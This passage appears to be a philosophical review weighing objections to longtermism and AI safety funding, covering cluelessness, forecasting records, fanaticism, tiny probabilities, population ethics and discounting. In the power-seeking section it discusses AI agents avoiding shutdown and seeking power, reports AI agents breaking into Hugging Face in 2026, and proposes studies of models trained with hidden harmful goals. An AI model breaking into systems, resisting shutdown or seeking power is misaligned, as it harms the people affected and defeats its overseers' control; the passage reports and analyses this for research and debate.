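Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, once she allows for uncertainty about the inputs. But on some reasonable views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For example, computers built around a star might support 10²⁵ happy lives at a time instead of 300 million. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would multiply the expected value of a settled star more than 30,000-fold.

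### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

Tarsney's model assumes that safety work makes survival more likely, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can know even that. Cluelessness means being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In one of Thorstad's examples, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and the government itself might have been bad.

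In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves separated harmless cases of uncertainty about distant effects from troubling ones. In a harmless case, such as a driver choosing whether to turn left or right, there is no more reason to expect good distant effects from one choice than from the other, so the driver can ignore them. Troubling cases have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for instance, changes a country's population size, economy and politics, and each of these changes could do lasting good or harm.

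AI safety seems to be a troubling case because work meant to reduce risk may also increase it. A better way of supervising AI systems makes each one less likely to cause a disaster, but also more useful, so companies may deploy them sooner and in riskier places. A public warning about superintelligence may persuade one government to regulate it and another to build it first.

Andreas Mogensen showed in 2021 that the problem can extend to ordinary charity. Suppose a donor can't settle on one probability and thinks a safety grant might do anything from raising the chance of catastrophe by two in a million to lowering it by three in a million. Mogensen considers a permissive rule under which she may choose any option unless another is better on every probability she takes seriously. The grant is better than doing nothing on some of these probabilities and worse on others, so the rule allows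 both. It would also allow her to give the money to almost any ordinary charity, because the long-run effects of doing so are just as unclear.

One reply is that she should use her best single estimate, even if it is rough. On this view, if the stakes are vast, leaning slightly towards thinking that the grant helps is enough reason to make it. This gives her a way to decide, but it bases a large decision on a very weak judgement.

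Longtermists more often reply that work on existential risk avoids the problem, because someone who expects the future to be worth having doesn't need to foresee its details. Thorstad answers that if experts missed three important factors in valuing this work, they have probably missed others. But his three corrections mostly change the estimate of how much good the work does, not whether it does good. To show that donors can't tell whether safety work helps or harms, a critic needs evidence that it backfires, and such evidence may well exist for some AI projects.

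### The record of long-range forecasting

Reducing an AI risk requires predictions about the next few decades, even if not about the year 3000. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts about politics and economics and found that experts often did little better than chance. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tarsney thinks Tetlock may have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion, because forecasts were still clearly better than chance at that range.

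There is little evidence about longer periods. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review of forecasts of at least ten years found that they supported only limited conclusions, because many were vague, gave no probabilities or were hard to grade for difficulty. A 2013 study of technology forecasts reported that long-term ones succeeded less often than random guesses would. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts of more than a century.

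This record is a reason to distrust detailed plans for the far future, but a weaker reason to doubt work on a danger that could arrive within ten years. Still, forecasts about AI have been wrong even over ten months, as the benchmark predictions of 2021 were, and a donor must predict both when dangerous systems will arrive and how a particular project will affect them.

### How much longtermism AI safety needs

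A person can accept most of these doubts and still think a few projects are worth funding. Greaves and Tarsney describe two forms of longtermism, one more demanding than the other.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What can improve the far future | Perhaps only direct work on dangerous technologies | A very wide range of actions |
| Whose choices it should guide | Donors, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers | Nearly everyone's, in nearly every decision |
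| How much money it could justify | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Possibly more than half, for decades |

They think the usual arguments support only the minimal form, because apart from preventing an existential catastrophe, most attempts to shape the far future rely on long, speculative chains of cause and effect. They see some promise in indirect work, such as better education and forecasting. They are less sure about faster economic growth, which could shorten a time of perils but could also bring AGI before the people in charge of it had good enough values.

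The case for AI safety needs only the minimal form of longtermism. Someone who finds it absurd to choose her breakfast based on its effects on the far future can still think that governments should spend more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Greaves and Tarsney also warn that the label "longtermist" can mislead donors by grouping hopeless projects with very valuable ones.

### If AI is less likely to seek power

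The minimal form needs a real danger to work on, and longtermists usually name AI as the largest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges a common argument for expecting danger from AI. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it and may permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks people often defend only the first claim, although the argument needs the third. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

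He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goals, but argues that the known examples often involve very simple systems and that language models understand human values much better. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, agents do better by keeping their options open. Being shut down ends all options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies that developers don't pick an agent's values at random from all the possible ones. Similarly, most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would make her a criminal, but that doesn't mean she was likely to become one.

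This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction. The test with GPT-4o is much weaker, because a model can answer a question correctly and still not act on that answer during a long task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 even though models of that generation could presumably have explained why they shouldn't. But breaking into a company is far from trying to rule the world, so the incident doesn't establish the strongest claim either.

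Thorstad cautiously concludes that doubts about the danger from AI may make other causes relatively more attractive to longtermists. His earlier model suggests that less danger from AI would weaken the argument for AI safety but could strengthen the longtermist argument for working on other risks. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century and half of it comes from AI. If AI turned out to pose no risk, the total would be 10%, and cutting the risk from pandemics by one percentage point would be worth 0.1 centuries instead of 0.05. An AI catastrophe also doesn't have to involve a system that seeks power, since a dictator could use an obedient one.

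### Evidence that safety work changes the odds

Researchers can test the steps between a research grant and a safer future, using Tarsney's four conditions as a guide to where to look. They cannot observe whether the grant saved humanity, because that would require comparing history with and without it.

To test whether AI safety work is tractable, one team could train AI models to have hidden harmful goals, and other teams could try to find those goals with and without a new safety method. A method that kept working as the models became more capable would be a promising sign. If it worked only on weak models, it would probably fail when it mattered most. The researchers would also have to check whether companies that adopted the method released riskier systems sooner, since that could cancel the benefit.

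Historians of the field could estimate what would have happened anyway by recording how long after one group makes a discovery a second group makes it independently. If the gap is usually under six months, most safety grants only bring discoveries forward by six months or less. That could still be decisive if a dangerous system appeared in the meantime.

Persistence is easier to observe over years than over centuries. Safety rules that survived changes of government, new company leadership and strong commercial pressure would be more likely to have a lasting influence than rules that were dropped at the first of these. Even a public body created to work on AI safety can change direction quickly, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did in 2025 when it changed its name and narrowed its remit.

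The time of perils hypothesis needs separate evidence. If serious cyberattacks and laboratory accidents became steadily rarer as AI made both attackers and defenders more capable, it would be more plausible that safe AI could lower the other risks. If they became more common even where defenders had the best systems, Thorstad's assumption of a constant high risk would look closer to the truth, or even too optimistic.

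Before they pay for a project, funders could also ask for forecasts, such as the chance that a major developer will be using the project's results in five years. They could later publish how accurate the forecasts were.

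## Whether vast numbers and small probabilities should set priorities

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ people. The gamble's expected value is:

10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as the certain option saves. But there is a 99.9999999999% chance that the gamble saves nobody and the million people die. Fanaticism means preferring a chance of enormous value to a certain moderate good, however small the chance. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks each extra life adds as much value as the last has to be fanatical.

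Even if AI safety work can improve the far future, one person's contribution is very unlikely to make the difference. Premise 7 (long-run effects should weigh heavily in today's decisions) may therefore depend on bets that are very unlikely to succeed. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a woman on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the prize in years is a 1 followed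 by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that the ticket works is below one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

She can respond in three ways. She can be reckless and accept every swap. She can be timid and at some point refuse a tiny extra risk, however much the prize grows. Or she can deny that if the second ticket is better than the first, and the third is better than the second, the third must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unpalatable.

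Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts recklessness. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives. His argument favours the research even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

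"In Defense of Fanaticism", by Hayden Wilkinson, argues that a tiny probability of an enormous amount of value can be better than a guarantee of a modest amount. Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities, such as that the right choice today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even though nothing we do now can affect it.

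Suppose a timid donor caps the total value of the world's history at 1,000 units. She can add ten units for certain or take a 2% chance of adding 900. If history so far has a value of zero, the gamble is worth 0.02 × 900 = 18 units, so she should take it. If the ancient Egyptians' happiness already contributed 600 units, winning can add only 400 before the total reaches the cap. The gamble is then worth 8 units, and she should refuse it. Her choice depends on how happy people were thousands of years ago, although nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem.

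But fanaticism may not favour AI safety. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. A consistent fanatic might therefore fund the positronium research instead of AI safety.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected value will almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Gamblers can rely on averages if they play often enough, but each of us lives only once and makes few large decisions.

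Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on many people's decisions, so some of their unlikely attempts will succeed. This argument works for thousands of unrelated research projects, but less well if everyone is trying to prevent the same AI catastrophe, because there is then only one outcome, whether humanity survives.

Monton's rule also needs careful wording. If a lottery has enough equally likely prizes, the chance of winning each one falls below the cut-off, and somebody who ignored them all would treat a ticket as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores only the extreme best and worst results, except to break ties. It avoids this problem but is still timid.

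People who would ignore very small probabilities disagree about where to set the cut-off. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three suggestions. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion.

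### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Longtermists often reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny, and the median estimate among AI researchers is about 5%. But a donor needs to know how much her money would change that risk. The table below uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. It assumes that smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects and that a researcher's whole career costs $5 million.

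| Event | Probability | Buffon's cut-off | Condorcet's cut-off | Monton's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe happens | 1 in 20 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| One researcher prevents it | 1 in 20 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A $10,000 donation prevents it | 1 in ten billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

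The reply that the probabilities aren't tiny is therefore true of the danger itself and plausible for the chance that a large government programme would avert it, but not for the chance that one donor would. Greaves and MacAskill accept this difference. They point out that cyclists wear helmets even though the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is only about one in a million, so society isn't fanatical to act on a chance ten times larger. They concede that few ordinary decisions depend on chances as small as one in ten billion.

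*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that the helmet example doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices for a one in a million chance of an enormous gain. A helmet costs very little, and few people would give up their house to avoid a single 35-mile ride.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also has odd results when people act together. If 100,000 donors each have $10,000, together they can fund the $1 billion programme, but nobody gives if each donor ignores her own one in ten billion chance. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues, according to a summary, that longtermism can survive even if people discount small probabilities.

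Still, a cut-off can remove the largest numbers from the calculation. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in a billion chance that people will ever settle the Solar System. The chance that her $10,000 prevents a catastrophe and people then settle the Solar System is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁹, which is below even Monton's cut-off. She would have to leave those future people out and count only the more likely futures on Earth.

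Rejecting fanaticism still leaves a case for large AI safety programmes. It could remove the case for a gift from a single donor, if she judges that gift in isolation and ignores probabilities below a high cut-off. It also weakens the claim that AI safety is astronomically better than other causes.

### Invented numbers

Another objection is that people can make a project look better than any cause by inventing numbers. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. But someone else could claim that $10,000 spent on his new theory of physics has a one in 10²⁰ chance of making 10⁴⁵ extra lives possible. His project would then be worth 10²⁵ lives in expectation, 100 billion times as many as the donation. He has no evidence, but nobody can prove that his probability should be lower. By contrast, estimates of how many lives bednets save come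 from measuring malaria deaths.

Longtermists can answer that a donor who refuses to guess at an unmeasured risk, and so ignores it, is in effect guessing that it is zero. They can also give extravagant claims much lower probabilities. But a donor still wouldn't know whether a probability of one in 10²⁰ is low enough, and the result depends entirely on that.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes two kinds of low probability. The chance of winning a fair lottery is an objective fact about the lottery. A donor's estimate that a donation has a one in ten billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe mostly reflects uncertainty about how the world works. The donor could take the lottery odds at face value and still round the estimate about AI down to zero.

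People tend to prefer known odds. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour they have to pick. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational. They add that it needn't count against reducing existential risk, because the future is already uncertain. Suppose you will win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees you $100, even though the odds of each bet are unknown. Safety work might similarly make the world's prospects less uncertain, although it could also have unknown side effects.

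The objection is strongest against ranking causes by whose advocates can multiply the largest numbers. AI risk has some evidence that the imaginary theory of physics lacks, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Accepting the objection therefore removes AI safety's astronomical lead over other causes and leaves a case that depends on the quality of the evidence. A stricter critic who refuses to act on unmeasured probabilities would have to drop most work on AI catastrophes, along with much of the work on preventing nuclear war.

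### Whether it is a loss if people are never born

The vast number of possible future people matters only if failing to create happy people is a loss. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so an extra happy person makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count, so nobody loses out by never being born. Greaves and colleagues describe this view as caring about improving people's lives but not about creating good ones.

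Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living (one unit of wellbeing each) are better than ten billion people with excellent lives (100 units each), because the first population has ten trillion units in total and the second has one trillion. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in constant agony, since she wouldn't otherwise exist.

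In his 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya challenged the total view by taking seriously the common intuition that adding happy people to the world is morally neutral. If that intuition is right, most of the value in the longtermist calculations disappears.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that safety work could still improve the lives of a vast population under an AI ruler. This reply doesn't cover the case where an AI system kills everyone and leaves no conscious beings behind. Another problem is that different rulers would lead to different people being born, so hardly anyone would exist in both futures. On a strict person-affecting view, neither future is better for people who would exist in only one of them.

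Greaves and MacAskill think the strict view, which counts only people who will exist anyway, is implausible, partly because it would give governments little duty to protect future people from climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and climate policy changes which people those will be. A looser view could compare the two possible populations person by person, and would usually count a better AI ruler as an improvement.

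Suppose the strict view is right, and only the eight billion people alive today count. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, $1 billion of AI safety spending saves:

8 billion × 1/100,000 = 80,000 expected lives

That is $12,500 per life, far below the $11.8 million the US government will pay to prevent a death but about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On these numbers, someone with a strict person-affecting view would not put AI safety ahead of global health, but would still have a case for spending public money on AI safety.

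### Many small benefits against a few grave harms

Most people would not let someone die to spare others a mild headache, however many others there were. Some philosophers conclude that small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. They could use this to argue against donating to AI safety, because a $10,000 donation lowers each person's risk of death by only one in ten billion, while the same amount spent on bednets would save two or three children.

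The comparison depends on when we measure the benefit. Before anyone knows whether there will be a catastrophe, each person gains only a slightly better chance of surviving. But if the donation prevents a catastrophe, each person it saves gains as much as a child saved from malaria. If we judge by final outcomes, we are comparing deaths with deaths, so the headache example doesn't apply.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the objection would rule out other plausible duties. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could only slightly improve any other person's prospects, yet he might still have had a duty to fight. They admit that such examples differ from AI safety in an important way, because the soldier doesn't have to pass up a chance to save many people he can identify.

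The objection to setting priorities by small probabilities has less force against large programmes. A programme that lowered everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would benefit each person about as much as avoiding the risk of cycling 350 miles. This benefit is small, but people pay for safety improvements of this size. The objection could still justify putting malaria prevention ahead of AI safety, especially for individual donors, but it does not show that governments should ignore AI.

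### Discounting for time alone

Many of these numbers would also shrink if we cared less about events simply because they happen later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the value of saving a life in 1,000 years falls by a factor of:

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

Saving 21,000 people in the year 3026 would then count about as much as saving one today. If ten billion people lived in every century, the whole future would be worth roughly ten billion present lives, even if humanity lasted for a billion years. A one in ten billion chance of saving that future would be worth about one life, less than the 2.5 lives that $10,000 of bednets would save.

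Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but they say almost all moral philosophers and many economists reject it. In a survey of economists who specialise in the subject, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. Applied to the past, the same rule uncomfortably implies that a king in 1026 should have thought preventing one death in his own time mattered more than preventing 20,000 in ours.

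A calculation of expected value should already allow for the risk of extinction, which people sometimes cite to defend discounting. If the risk were 20% every century, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That would reduce the value of saving lives 1,000 years from now about ninefold, whereas a 1% annual discount would reduce it about 21,000-fold. Extinction risk would justify a 1% annual discount only if it were about 63% per century, in which case preventing extinction would be very urgent.

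Discounting future lives only because they come later removes the longtermist argument almost entirely. It hardly affects the argument based on people alive today, because an AI catastrophe could happen within a few decades. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life saved in 20 years still counts for 82% as much as one saved now.

### Duties to people alive today

Someone could accept the total view and a zero discount rate but think that doing the most good is only one part of morality. They could then hold that people now alive have the first claim on our help, because we can meet them, cooperate with them and make promises to them. Critics such as Gebru add that many people now alive are already suffering because of AI.

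Greaves and colleagues agree that people don't always have to do what has the best results. You may refuse to wade into a shallow pond to fetch a child's football because it would ruin your clothes, but you must wade in if the child is drowning. They argue that giving to longtermist causes is more like saving the drowning child, because it does far more good than the alternatives at little personal sacrifice. But a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets passes over real children who need help now for a future benefit that may never arrive.

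Greaves and MacAskill also write that short-run value "should not weigh heavily in our decision-making", which critics could read as permission to neglect the poor. In their longer paper, they try to prevent this by comparing only projects that do no net harm in the near future. However, they measure harm against a world in which somebody wastes the money, so moving $4,000 from bednets to AI safety doesn't count as harming the child who dies of malaria.

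The philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermism draws attention away from the economic and political arrangements that cause suffering now. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk around its own hopes for technology. They want more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

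If cutting existential risk by even one in a trillion is worth more lives than there are people alive today, a government that followed this calculation without moral limits could use it to excuse censorship, mass surveillance or killing.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss this problem using the French Revolution. They don't think longtermism would justify the guillotine, even if the Revolution had good long-term consequences. They believe prohibitions on such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

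The first answer relies on a moral rule from outside the calculation, so it protects people only if those in power accept the rule. The second may not reassure people under a government that claims to face an emergency. Longtermists can add that they have their own reason to fear concentrated power, because a dictator with advanced AI could lock in bad values permanently.

If people alive today came first, AI safety would no longer automatically take priority over other causes, but a government could still fund it to protect its own citizens. The worry about power is a reason to be careful about how governments and companies pursue safety. Someone with that worry could support public safety testing and outside inspection of AI companies while opposing any plan to put one government or company in charge of the most powerful systems.
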